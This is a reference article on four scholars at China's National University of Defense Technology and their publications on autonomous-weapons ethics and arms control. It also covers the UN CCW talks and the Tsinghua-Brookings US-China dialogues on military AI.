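# Scholars of China's National University of Defense Technology on military AI ethics and arms control

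## The scholars, their university and the dispute over autonomous weapons

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is a Chinese military university in Changsha, Hunan province. It trains officers and does weapons-related research. A few of its scholars also write about whether and how states should limit weapons that choose and attack targets without a human deciding each time. The main ones are Zhu Qichao, Xu Nengwu, Long Kun and Liu Yangyue. Zhu has also helped lead unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts on AI and security. Foreign readers take an interest in these scholars because they work inside the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, but publish in ordinary academic journals. It is unclear how far their writing reflects or influences the PLA's views.

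### The university and its think tank

NUDT answers to the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party commands the PLA. Li Xiang, a general and specialist in electronic information, has been its president since December 2019. According to NUDT's *About*, the university began in 1953 as the PLA's Military Academy of Engineering in the north-eastern city of Harbin, moved south to Changsha in 1970 and took its present name in 1978. A reorganisation in 2017 merged it with several other institutions, including a university of international relations and schools of communications and electronic engineering. It now has more than 4,000 faculty.

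NUDT presents itself abroad mainly as a place of research. Its *At A Glance* describes 14 colleges and institutes that emphasize engineering but also cover law, literature, economics and military science, and it lists the Tianhe supercomputers and the BeiDou satellite positioning system among the university's achievements. This description is fair but incomplete. NUDT professors supervise doctoral students and publish in journals, as professors do elsewhere, but their employer is the PLA, and many of the students will become its officers. An article by an NUDT professor therefore falls somewhere between an official statement and independent scholarship, and how close it is to either can vary from article to article.

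Two of the scholars, Zhu and Long, had a second affiliation. They signed their 2019 review of an American book on autonomous weapons as members of the 国防科技战略研究智库, roughly the "think tank for strategic research on defence science and technology". The think tank belongs to their military university and takes its staff from the university's colleges. Zhu was a research fellow there and Long an intern research fellow. They came from different colleges, so the think tank seems to cut across departments. Judging by its name, its job is to advise on how technology affects strategy. It is hard to establish much else about it, including when it began and whether commanders read its work.

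### The four scholars

Zhu Qichao is the most senior of the four whose rank is on record. In 2019 he directed the Institute of National Security and Military Strategy, part of NUDT's college for interdisciplinary studies. By October 2021 he was a professor and deputy director of NUDT's Institute for Defense Technology and Strategic Studies, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (CISS, 2021). That institute's English name is close to the think tank's Chinese name, and the two may be the same body or parts of one, though CISS does not connect them. Zhu studies security strategy, particularly how new technology affects it.

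Long Kun was a master's student in NUDT's college of arts and sciences when he wrote the review with Zhu, who ran an institute. Long also wrote with Xu Nengwu, whose subject is arms control. In 2018 Xu and Ge Hongchang published an article on lethal autonomous weapons and their control, and Zhu and Long put it first in their list of notable research on the subject. Xu and Long published a study of the UN debates in 2019. Xu's titles and present post are harder to establish than Zhu's.

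Liu Yangyue comes from the social sciences. *Liu Yangyue*, a profile on the website of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists him as an associate professor in NUDT's College of Humanities and Social Sciences. The profile is undated, and the college's name differs from the one Long gave in 2019, so it may describe an older arrangement of the university and does not establish Liu's current post. Zhu's and Long's posts may also have changed, since the ones given here date from 2019 and 2021.

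### What makes a weapon autonomous

People who argue about autonomous weapons often have different machines in mind. Zhu and Long (2019) observe in *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How Autonomous Weapons Will Transform Future Warfare") that some think of the killer robots in the *Terminator* films and others of a robot vacuum cleaner. To clarify the term, they use the definition given by Paul Scharre, whose work they are reviewing. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the American directive on autonomy in weapons. Zhu and Long knew his book, *Army of None*, closely because they had translated it into Chinese with a colleague, Wang Shu. Scharre defines autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task by itself. It doesn't imply consciousness or free will, and it varies along three dimensions.

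One aspect of autonomy is the task the machine performs. Tasks differ in importance, complexity and risk, and a machine can do one of them alone while people do the rest. A missile that steers itself has autonomy in steering but may not have it in choosing what to hit, which matters far more for the law and ethics of war. Calling a weapon "autonomous" without naming the task leaves out most of the information.

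Another is the human's place in the decision loop. The loop comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist, who broke combat down into four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. The side that completes the steps faster, and accurately, tends to win. Scharre sorts weapons by where the person stands in relation to this cycle:

- **In the loop.** The machine does part of the work, then stops and waits for a human command before going on. Zhu and Long class such weapons as semi-autonomous, and their example is the precision-guided munition, which homes in on a target that a person has picked.
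- **On the loop.** The machine runs through all four steps, while a person watches and can step in. This is supervised autonomy. The example is Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for defending ships, which can engage incoming missiles under the eyes of its crew.
- **Out of the loop.** The machine completes the cycle with nobody supervising it. The example of this full autonomy is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that flies over an area looking for enemy radars and dives onto one when it finds it.

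The remaining dimension is the machine's sophistication. An old thermostat is automatic because it reacts to a single threshold. A programmable digital thermostat is automated because it weighs several inputs according to rules. A driverless car is autonomous because the passenger gives it a destination and it plans the route. As systems grow more complex, their users find it harder to predict what they will do, so a human supervisor may not know when to interrupt them.

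Zhu and Long define autonomous weapons inconsistently. Following Scharre, they first define an autonomous weapon as one that searches for a target, decides to strike and strikes, all on its own. They then divide autonomous weapons into semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous ones. But a semi-autonomous weapon waits for a human command, so it is not autonomous by the first definition. This hardly matters in a book review, but a treaty's definition would decide which weapons its rules cover, and definitions are one of the things states have failed to agree on.

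Zhu and Long describe militaries' practical reasons for moving people further out of the loop. A single American Predator drone needs dozens of people to fly it and study what it sees, so more autonomy would save labour. Machines also react faster, which matters most when many missiles arrive at once. A weapon that needs no instructions keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link.

Human control does not guarantee a good decision either, since a person can approve a machine's mistake or overrule a machine that was right. Zhu and Long retell two of Scharre's cases. In Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence unit shot down a friendly Tornado jet after the system mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The operators had trusted the machine too much. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and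 shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. On Scharre's reading, that crew trusted its automated system too little.

Much of the legal worry concerns international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. A machine might comply easily in the deep sea or in space, where there are no civilians. In a town it would have to tell fighters from bystanders, recognise when a wounded man has stopped fighting, and weigh lives against military advantage. Zhu and Long reported in 2019 that AI could not yet do the moral reasoning this takes. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians unlawfully, there might also be nobody to hold responsible, a problem that lawyers call the accountability gap.

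### How the UN talks work

Since 2014 states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They hold the formal talks in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a body of state delegates that dates from 2016. This account of its procedure follows RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore that sent observers to both of the group's sessions in 2025. The GGE's current mandate, which dates from 2023, is to formulate elements that a later agreement could use. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft of these elements in July 2024. Delegates call it the "rolling text", and it covers definitions, prohibitions and restrictions, and accountability. The GGE then reports to a review conference of the treaty, which normally meets every five years, with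 one due at the end of 2026. Even a full agreement on the elements would only open the way to negotiating a binding treaty. Both the GGE and the conference decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

The effect of that rule was clear in December 2021. Khan (2021) reported in *杀手机器人何时才能被叫停* ("When Will Killer Robots Be Stopped?") that many countries wanted a ban, but the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among those opposing any legally binding limits. After eight years of talks, the delegates could agree on little more than to keep talking, with no clear goal. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns for a ban, called the outcome a complete failure.

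Consensus is hard to reach partly because states disagree about what they are regulating. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) favours a broad definition. Its 2016 paper for the Geneva talks, *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点*, defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC accepts that this includes some weapons already in service, and sees that as an advantage because governments can test their ideas against existing weapons. Others prefer a narrower definition that covers only the most worrying systems. By 2025, RSIS reports, delegates broadly agreed that a definition should mention selecting and engaging targets, but they were still divided over whether to add "identification". Some took the term to include finding a new target, while others took it to mean only classifying one.

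States also disagree about human control. Some objected that the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was too vague, while others thought the law should be expanded to include it. Zhu Rongsheng, Qiao and Su (2023), in *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* ("The Alliance Politics of 'Human Control' in the Global Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons"), attribute the disagreement to different ideas of what control means in the technology, in operations and in the decision itself. (This Zhu is a researcher at another Chinese institution, Qiyuan Laboratory, and is not connected with the NUDT group's work.) They find the sharpest split between a group of developed countries around the United States and a coalition of thirteen developing countries. Impatience with the process has grown, and SIPRI describes pressure from several sides to move the subject to other forums. Austria led resolutions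 on it in the UN General Assembly in 2023 and 2024.

### Publications, meeting records and official papers

The scholars' own publications are the most direct evidence of what they think, but they wrote them as employees of the PLA. They cannot publish classified work, and they have good reason not to contradict the stated line of the Party or the government. For example, at the end of their 2019 review, after many pages of mostly friendly summary, Zhu and Long object to Scharre's criticism of China and Russia and to his use of the Japanese name for islands that China claims. They may well have meant these objections, but they would also have found it awkward to leave such passages unanswered, so a reader cannot tell how much they wrote from conviction and how much from duty.

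A second difficulty with the review is that most of the opinions in it are Scharre's. Zhu and Long express their own views in their comments on him. For instance, they credit him with going straight to the heart of the matter when he argues that the laws of war bind people, so people must keep control of life-and-death decisions. This is good evidence that two NUDT scholars endorsed the idea in public, but we cannot infer from it what they advised in private or whether colleagues in weapons research agreed.

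Records of meetings come closer to live discussion, but the hosts write them and choose what to include. The unofficial US-China meetings are Track II dialogues, in which experts talk without authority to negotiate for their governments. CISS, which co-hosted the October 2021 round with the Brookings Institution in Washington, reports that more than 20 people took part and names four of them. It attributes most of the substance to "both sides" or to "some experts". Zhu is named as the moderator of a session, but the account includes no statement of his own on the issues. Such a record can show that he attended and what the hosts were willing to publish, but it is weak evidence of his opinions and even weaker evidence of what the participants could not agree on.

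China's official papers for the CCW talks, by contrast, state the position the government is prepared to defend before other states, and a scholar's advice can be compared with them line by line. But they do not name their drafters. If an idea from a NUDT article appears in a later official paper, the diplomats may have taken it from the scholar, or both may have drawn on unpublished internal guidance. Dates help a little, since an article cannot have shaped an earlier paper. But even an article that came first may only have repeated what officials had already decided.

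## What the scholars have published on autonomous weapons and military AI risk

Between 2018 and 2020 the four scholars published at least six articles on autonomous weapons, alone, with each other or with colleagues. They broadly agree that the weapons are hard to limit because the strongest military powers expect to gain from them. They disagree on the remedy. Liu thought a concrete control regime unlikely and preferred softer rules, while Long and Xu proposed a binding ban with verification.

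### Liu's case for soft law

Liu, in *Autonomous Weapons in the Context of Global Security Governance* (2018), found that the campaign against these weapons was driven mainly by moral objections, above all to machines making the decision to kill. Security arguments contributed less. Other new technologies carry similar security risks, and states have strong strategic reasons to build and use autonomous weapons, so the major powers have little interest in a serious agreement. Campaigners also struggled to define what they wanted to control. Liu concluded that a concrete control regime was unlikely and recommended "soft law", meaning declarations or codes of conduct that shape behaviour without being legally binding.

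His forecast has held up fairly well, since by 2025 delegates in Geneva were still drafting elements for a possible agreement. But the obvious weakness of soft law is that a state giving up a useful weapon because of a declaration has little assurance that its rivals will do the same.

Xu also took up the subject in 2018, in his article with Ge on autonomous weapons and arms control. In 2019 he and Long set out where states at the CCW agreed and disagreed on technical, ethical, legal and military questions. The states agreed on little. Zhu and Long referred readers to that study in their 2019 review of Scharre's book, and wrote that states had broadly accepted that people must, at a minimum, keep whatever ability to intervene is necessary. States still disagreed on definitions, and nobody knew how armies would use such weapons.

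### Long and Xu's proposal for a binding ban

Long and Xu went furthest towards a concrete proposal in a 2020 article whose title translates as "Arms Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Dilemmas, Ways Out and Strategies for Participation". They begin with the obstacles, which include unclear definitions and the unwillingness of the great powers. Zhu, Chen and Long (2020), in *无人机作战与纳卡冲突* ("Drone Warfare and the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict"), cite Long and Xu for an example from August 2018, when CCW delegates proposed a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, but the United States and others opposed it and the proposal failed. Small and developing countries, which had less to give up, pressed hardest for limits.

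Long and Xu identify military temptation as another obstacle. Autonomous weapons could increase speed and save manpower, and fear makes them more attractive. Following Scharre, Zhu and Long had written in 2019 that each state builds these weapons because it worries that another will have them first. The technology also spreads easily because much of it is software, which anyone can copy for free and send across a border in moments.

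The accountability gap, though listed as an obstacle, is mainly a reason to want limits. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a group of farmers after misidentifying them as fighters. The commander who launched it may not have foreseen the error, the programmers did not intend it, and a court cannot punish a machine. Zhu and Long wrote in their 2019 review that accountability lets victims or their families see an offender punished, and that the prospect of punishment deters later crimes. They also reported Scharre's greater worry, that soldiers may kill more casually if nobody has to answer for the deaths. The gap also makes a treaty harder to enforce, since states would first have to agree on who bears the blame.

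The last obstacle is technical, because inspectors cannot tell an autonomous weapon's software from civilian code. A program that identifies vehicles in video may be used by a traffic authority or in a missile, and inspectors may not be able to tell which from the code.

Long and Xu offer four remedies:

- **Better Article 36 reviews.** Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check whether international law would forbid a new weapon. Stronger reviews need no agreement on a new treaty, but each government judges its own weapons, and the United States has never ratified the protocol.
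- **A new CCW protocol.** The CCW is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995. Because the CCW works by consensus, this remedy depends on the same great powers whose unwillingness Long and Xu describe.
- **A ban confined to fully autonomous weapons.** States could keep weapons that wait for a person's command or work under a person's supervision.
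- **Binding verification.** States would have to let others check that they were complying. This would be a large step for the CCW, whose existing protocols do not provide for international inspections.

Binding verification does not solve the software problem, because inspectors whom a treaty obliges a state to admit may still be unable to recognise a banned weapon. In nuclear arms control, inspectors can count missiles and measure material. A banned autonomous weapon may look exactly like a permitted one, because the difference can lie in a few lines of code that determine whether the machine waits for a command. A state would have good reason to refuse to show inspectors the code, since an enemy who knew how the weapon recognised its targets could learn to fool it. Even if the state did show them the code, it could load another version after they left.

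The Israeli Harop, which Azerbaijan used in its 2020 war with Armenia, illustrates the difficulty. It is a successor to the fully autonomous Harpy. Zhu, Chen and Long noted that a person can control the Harop's attack through a data link, but that it was unclear whether the weapon had also kept the Harpy's automatic mode. The manufacturer declined to comment. The three specialists therefore could not say whether the Harop would fall under the kind of ban that Long and Xu proposed in 2020. Inspectors would have closer access to the weapon, but would still have to examine its software to settle the question.

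Limiting the ban to fully autonomous weapons makes it harder to verify. The great powers might accept a narrow ban because they would keep most of what they have, but a single software change could turn a permitted weapon into a prohibited one. A ban on whole classes of hardware would be easier to verify but much harder to negotiate. Inspectors might still catch crude violations, such as a weapon that cannot receive human commands, and they could examine records after a suspicious attack. These checks would help, but they would fall well short of assuring states that their rivals are complying.

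### Law, conscience and weapons that target people

Long and Xu argue for limits on autonomous weapons by appealing to the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to keep civilian harm proportionate, the protection of people who surrender, and public conscience. The 2019 review explains in more detail why machines have trouble with these duties. Image recognition can identify military equipment fairly well in favourable conditions, but clutter and deliberate deception can defeat it. People are harder to identify, because soldiers, police, insurgents and civilians may all be present and look alike. A machine can recognise a prisoner easily enough, but recognising someone who is trying to surrender is harder because it would have to judge whether the gesture is sincere. An enemy could exploit a machine that accepted every such gesture.

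The Martens clause, which dates from 1899, keeps people under the protection of "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty rule covers them. Campaigners therefore argue that widespread revulsion at killer robots has legal weight. Scharre doubted that the idea could achieve much, and Zhu and Long reported in 2019 that international law does not contain it. This is mistaken, because the phrase appears in Additional Protocol I and in the preamble of the CCW. The real difficulty, which they also mention, is that nobody has a fixed way to measure public conscience. Long's 2020 article with Xu gives the idea more weight than Scharre did.

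Long and Xu also suggest banning weapons that target people while tolerating those that target objects. One of the four options Scharre proposed is similar. A machine that attacks only radars does not have to tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle. The ban would still allow automatic defences against incoming missiles, which militaries need most. Inspectors would also have some hardware to check, such as a seeker that can detect only radar signals.

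But many weapons can attack both people and equipment. According to Zhu, Chen and Long, Azerbaijan used drones first to strike air defences, then armour and transport, and then to kill soldiers in order to frighten the rest. People directed those attacks, but autonomous versions of the drones could follow the same sequence. Attacks on vehicles and radar stations can also kill their crews. The rule would therefore have to govern how armies use some weapons as well as which weapons they own, and inspectors cannot tell how a weapon will be used by examining it in a hangar.

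### What Zhu and Long took from Scharre

The 2019 review is the scholars' longest discussion of accidents and crises. On accidents, Scharre begins with the stock market, where automated trading programs have caused sudden crashes before people could step in. He fears a "flash war" in which military systems, especially in cyberspace, react to one another just as fast. He draws on Charles Perrow, a sociologist who argued that accidents are a normal product of complex systems. Scharre finds that two American military programmes, the navy's submarine safety programme and the Aegis ship-defence system, came close to high reliability, and he credits human intervention. Zhu and Long present this favourably and offer no other explanation.

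Zhu and Long are more cautious about crisis stability, the likelihood that two states in a confrontation can avoid war. Scharre gives arguments on both sides. A weapon that needs no radio link makes an enemy's satellites less tempting to attack, which could calm a crisis. But the same weapon might keep fighting after leaders had decided to stop. He compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because news of the peace settlement had not reached them. Unpredictability could also help if it frightened leaders into caution. However, machines cannot grasp what an opposing leader intends or see that it is time to back down. Zhu and Long themselves concluded that it was too early to say whether autonomous weapons would strengthen or weaken stability.

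The summary could mislead a reader about the scholars' own views on human dignity. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a machine violates a person's dignity by killing on the basis of an algorithm, even if it kills fewer people overall. Scharre replies that war has never guaranteed anyone a dignified death and that death by machine gun or bomb is no more dignified. Zhu and Long set out his reply at length without contradicting it. But they had evidently not adopted it, because a year later Zhu, Chen and Long themselves wrote that handing life-and-death decisions to robots could damage human dignity, and they called this and the accountability gap especially prominent problems.

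They make few direct criticisms of the book. Besides the political complaints, they say that Scharre does not explain how weaker states will eventually gain from autonomous weapons, as he predicts, and that he barely develops his four proposals for arms control.

### From drones to national security

The article on the Nagorno-Karabakh war is better evidence of what the scholars think, because it does not summarise someone else's book. It also records Zhu's promotion to deputy director of the think tank.

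Zhu, Chen and Long argue that armed drones already strain the law of war. Technology may help an operator identify targets, but distance weakens the inhibition against killing, so a person at a screen may be less careful than one who can see the victim. They cite a count of 14,040 American drone strikes since 2010 that killed about 9,000 people, at least 910 of them civilians. They also argue that drones threaten proportionality, because a country that risks no pilots will go to war more readily. Here they confuse proportionality in an attack with the decision to start a war, which other rules govern.

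Zhu, Chen and Long also warn of an arms race, and blame American and Israeli exports in particular for spreading the technology. They do not mention that China exports armed drones. In the same article, they draw practical military lessons. They expect small drones to become more autonomous and to attack in swarms, and conclude that a future drone power will need strong defences against drones as well as the means to attack.

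Zhu's interest in military competition goes back at least to 2017, when he and Long wrote about algorithmic warfare, a concept the Pentagon put forward that year. He was directing the think tank by the time he returned to the concept in *AI Empowerment of National Security* (2025), which describes algorithms as a new type of weapon system. He published the article in issue 9 of *Frontiers*, the academic edition of the magazine *People's Forum*. The English version is an unofficial translation that is reliable for his overall argument but not for nuances of wording.

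Zhu warns that people may be unable to explain an AI system's decisions, which can hide bias and make it difficult to hold officials to account. He also warns that several systems acting together may behave in ways nobody predicted, that countries that depend on foreign technology become vulnerable, and that regulation lags behind the technology everywhere. He proposes technical remedies such as AI that people can interpret and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software behaves as specified. He also wants stricter supervision for riskier uses, a list of prohibited uses in core areas of national security, and audits of algorithms. Internationally, he favours UN talks on limiting the militarisation of AI, and dialogue with the United States and Europe to create "buffer zones" for managing risk.

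Zhu argues throughout for faster development. He wants China to make its own advanced chips, coordinate military and civilian research, and use AI to overtake its competitors. As an example of AI improving decisions, he cites a series of American exercises in which AI cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to under a minute, though that speed might alarm a reader worried about flash wars. He connects faster development with safety through a principle of giving development and security equal weight. In his view, safety measures make AI reliable enough to use, and domestic technology protects China from foreign pressure.

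That reasoning is coherent when safety and performance go together, as they do in a system that an enemy cannot easily fool, but it gives little guidance when they conflict. For example, a human check on each strike takes time, and Zhu does not say how much speed China should give up for it. He keeps "human supervision" in his model of decision-making, but he also writes that AI systems already act as "decision-making subjects" in some military command tasks. His argument does not draw on humanitarian law or the protection of civilians, which were prominent in the earlier articles. This may reflect the subject and the magazine more than a change of mind, since he was writing about national security as a whole for a publication of the Party's press.

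### How typical these views are

Many Chinese defence writers have misgivings about military AI. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that military researchers were beginning to debate safety, law and ethics, so the NUDT articles came early in that debate. Bresnick (2024), of Georgetown University's research centre CSET, examined 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that many experts worried that military AI would be untrustworthy. They often questioned whether the systems would work rather than whether anyone should use them. Metcalf (2022) observed that PLA authors often raise ethical concerns indirectly, by summarising Western scholars. Zhu and Long's review is consistent with this pattern.

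Zhu's 2025 argument for speed is also common. Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, studied 140 Chinese articles and found that their main theme was catching up with the United States.

*China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) offers the broadest comparison. It maps China's domestic debate using official, military and academic sources, a mix that suits NUDT scholars because they are both military and academic. It identifies three defining principles: ethics grounded in national sovereignty instead of universal rules, human control under the Party's leadership, and deliberate ambiguity that leaves room for both cooperation and national security. Because these principles are drawn from written sources, they don't show what share of PLA officers holds a given view.

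The NUDT articles fit the three principles to different degrees. Zhu's 2025 article is close to all three. He stresses sovereignty and "Chinese solutions", wants political institutions to restrain algorithms, and supports controls on militarisation without specifying which weapons they should cover. The 2019 and 2020 articles fit the first principle less well. They apply the same humanitarian law to every army, and Zhu and Long even praise Scharre for being concerned with humanity as a whole. Long and Xu also depart from the usual ambiguity, since a binding ban with inspections would commit China to terms other states could check.

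## What the records of US-China unofficial talks show

The clearest public evidence of Zhu Qichao's part in talks with American experts is Tsinghua University's account of one online meeting on 30 October 2021. It was the fifth round of a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, began in October 2019. The two institutions had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). Brookings and CISS have published a fair amount about how the dialogue works and what the two teams agreed on, but much less about who attended or what each person argued.

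### How the dialogue works

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, described its origins in a 2025 Brookings webinar with members of both teams, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. In about 2018, he and his colleagues feared an arms race in which each country would build up its military AI because it saw the other doing so. The two governments hardly communicated about the subject. Meserole also thought useful norms on nuclear weapons had begun between two powers and then spread, so a bilateral dialogue seemed a good place to start. After a forum at Tsinghua in July 2019, Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS.

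The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, funded the meetings, as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported in April 2024. The first round was in Beijing and the second in Munich. The dialogue then moved online during the pandemic, and the teams later went back to meeting in third countries.

The participants published nothing until December 2020, when Fu and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings, summarised the first three rounds in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. Meserole believed that privacy and shared dinners built trust. He also valued the memos that each team wrote before the early rounds, especially those on how AI systems fail. If each side thinks the other doesn't understand the dangers and will rush ahead, it has a reason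 to cut corners too. A memo from the other side's experts weakens that reason, though it can't show that their army takes the same precautions.

The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution in California, wrote many of them. She began with short cases to get people away from their prepared positions, and wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Some cases involved nuclear weapons. The Chinese team wrote scenarios too, and Schneider found that each side's choices revealed what it feared most. When the teams met in person, they sometimes put Chinese and American players on the same side.

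### The fifth round

The October 2021 round had two sessions. Ryan Hass of Brookings, the American project lead, moderated the first, in which the experts compared how each country defines key terms in military AI. Zhu, whom CISS calls the Chinese project lead, moderated the second. That title made him Hass's counterpart and implies he was more than a guest, but it doesn't show whether he chose the Chinese team, set its agenda or reported to anyone in the PLA.

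Zhu's session dealt with five scenarios in which autonomy and AI caused a conflict to escalate. Both sides stressed that AI weapons need mature safety mechanisms during development, production, deployment and operation, and that militaries should use them with extra caution and restraint in high-risk areas. Safeguards at every stage make sense because a weapon can fail for reasons its operator never sees. For example, Fu had pointed out the year before that an enemy might contaminate a system's training data so that it later supplies false reconnaissance and misleads commanders.

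But this agreement was so general that a government could accept both points without changing any of its weapons. CISS doesn't describe a particular mechanism or say who would check that it worked. "High-risk areas" could mean places, such as a disputed stretch of sea, or uses, such as nuclear command.

CISS does not describe the five scenarios either, or report how the experts thought each crisis would develop. It mentions no disagreements, although Schneider said the dialogue's games had exposed several points on which the teams disagreed or misread each other. Some of the experts wanted the next phase to make more of the project's findings public.

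### What the talks produced

Fu and Allen's article consists of two separate essays. In his, Allen lists the subjects of the first three rounds: targets that AI weapons should never attack, proportionality and human oversight, limits on training data, and the two countries' role in building international norms. Both teams affirmed that AI weapons should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". They didn't settle what counts as appropriate, a question that also divides states in Geneva. Allen cautioned that these were the experts' views and not necessarily their governments'.

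Fu thought the world was unlikely to agree on a total ban on AI weapons, and that "militarization is all but inevitable". She preferred making the weapons comply with existing law. Long and Xu proposed a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons that same year. The first public statement from the Chinese side of the dialogue was therefore more cautious than the boldest proposal from NUDT.

Fu also reported a Chinese suggestion to sort weapons into five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that states could specify the human role at each level. She attributed it to "the Chinese side" without naming anyone. Zhu may have contributed, as he had written about degrees of autonomy in 2019, but her essay does not connect him with the idea. She also did not define the levels, and without definitions two governments could easily place the same weapon on different ones.

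The teams soon found that they lacked a common vocabulary and set up a working group to compile a glossary. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They placed the definitions published by each government's agencies side by side and did not try to write shared ones. They published a glossary in August 2024, and by June 2026 each side had released three reports on terminology. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the working group in 2023, said that discussing a phrase such as "meaningful human control" helped the teams see why they understood it differently. This is useful preparation for a treaty, but it does not resolve the disagreement over definitions.

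The most detailed product of the talks is *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint paper by two Americans and two Chinese. In it, Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides a crisis into four phases: something starts it, a military system acts, the action does harm, and the injured state responds. The cause may be a technical failure or a government's decision. States can't regulate every possible cause at once, so they need a way to choose which to address first. They could multiply the probability of each crisis by its seriousness, but there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability. They could also count the scenarios in which each kind of system might cause a crisis, or begin with the systems closest to deployment. Sisson thinks all three methods are imperfect and doesn't prefer one.

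Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, replied that agreements on military AI face two problems in identifying the technology. The same software can run on civilian and military networks, and an observer often cannot tell whether a particular drone uses AI at all. The first problem also complicates Long and Xu's verification plan. Kahl proposed measures that need less inspection. The two countries could notify each other of drone swarm exercises, exchange their testing procedures without the code, and promise that a person would authorise any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime.

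Sun Chenghao of CISS wanted strict human control over nuclear command and lethal targeting, but would allow more autonomy in some surveillance and supply systems. He warned that the person "in the loop" is often a formality, with little real chance to intervene. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, focused more on mistrust, saying that what one country does for its own safety makes the other feel less safe. Neither Chinese author works for NUDT, so the paper is not evidence of what NUDT scholars think.

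### Which talks included NUDT scholars

Fu and Allen name no other participants in the first three rounds, and Brookings named none in its 2024 account of the ninth, so these accounts do not show whether Zhu attended those rounds or whether Xu, Long or Liu attended any. Zhu probably took part in more than one meeting, but this is an inference from his title as a project lead.

In more recent accounts, other people have the leading roles. Xiao, Dong and the cyberspace specialist Lu Chuanying represented the Chinese team at the January 2025 webinar. Hass recalled in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that Xiao was David Edelman's Chinese counterpart on stage when Edelman presented the dialogue at a UN conference in Geneva in mid-2026.

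The June 2026 report has five authors. Xiao, Sun and Dong are at CISS, and Lu has a post at Tongji University in Shanghai, according to Tsinghua CISS. Qi Haotian of Peking University wrote the chapter on military AI, where one might have expected an NUDT scholar. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) writes that both countries consider AI a key factor in the future military balance.

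Even so, it is unknown whether Zhu still takes part. Xiao said at the webinar that the project drew on a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, some of whom contributed without attending every round. A PLA employee may also find it harder than a civilian to appear on a public panel.

The records of other unofficial talks are just as hard to search for NUDT names. In May 2024 Chinese and American experts met in Thailand for a dialogue that seems to be separate from the Tsinghua-Brookings one, since it had taken up AI in about 2018. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, and an anonymous former American official, but names no Chinese participants. It describes the discussions more vividly than CISS does. In one exercise's scenario, an error in a weapon's algorithm caused it to kill another country's pilot. The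 players realised that nobody would believe this explanation unless the weapon's owner could point to serious safety work done beforehand, so the experts went on to draft standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents.

Organizers can name the participants in a dialogue while keeping what they said confidential. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists both delegations to an off-the-record dialogue on the digital economy, which also covered AI. Similar lists for the Tsinghua-Brookings rounds would settle most of the questions about Zhu's attendance.

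### Official talks and the Chinese military's reluctance

In May 2022 Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, argued in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* that China's military does not want to talk. He wrote that while he was at the center, the Pentagon twice asked the Chinese military for a dialogue on reducing the risks of AI, and both times the Chinese refused to put the subject on the agenda. This is first-hand evidence, though it comes from only one side.

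Zhu's role in the dialogue does not refute Allen, because moderating a discussion of hypothetical crises does not commit the PLA to anything. Edelman, who has worked in the US government, said that such talks let governments explore ideas and still deny any connection with the results. Zhu presumably needed his employer's permission to take part, so someone in the PLA must have seen some benefit in the contact, or at least no harm. The benefit may simply have been information about American thinking. The anonymous American in the Thailand talks assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect intelligence, and was not bothered by it.

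It would help to know whether Zhu briefed commanders after the talks. The American team at the talks in Thailand met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant told DefenseScoop that he could only hope the Chinese did something similar. Schneider said in January 2025 that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the dialogue's members were still waiting for comparable statements from China.

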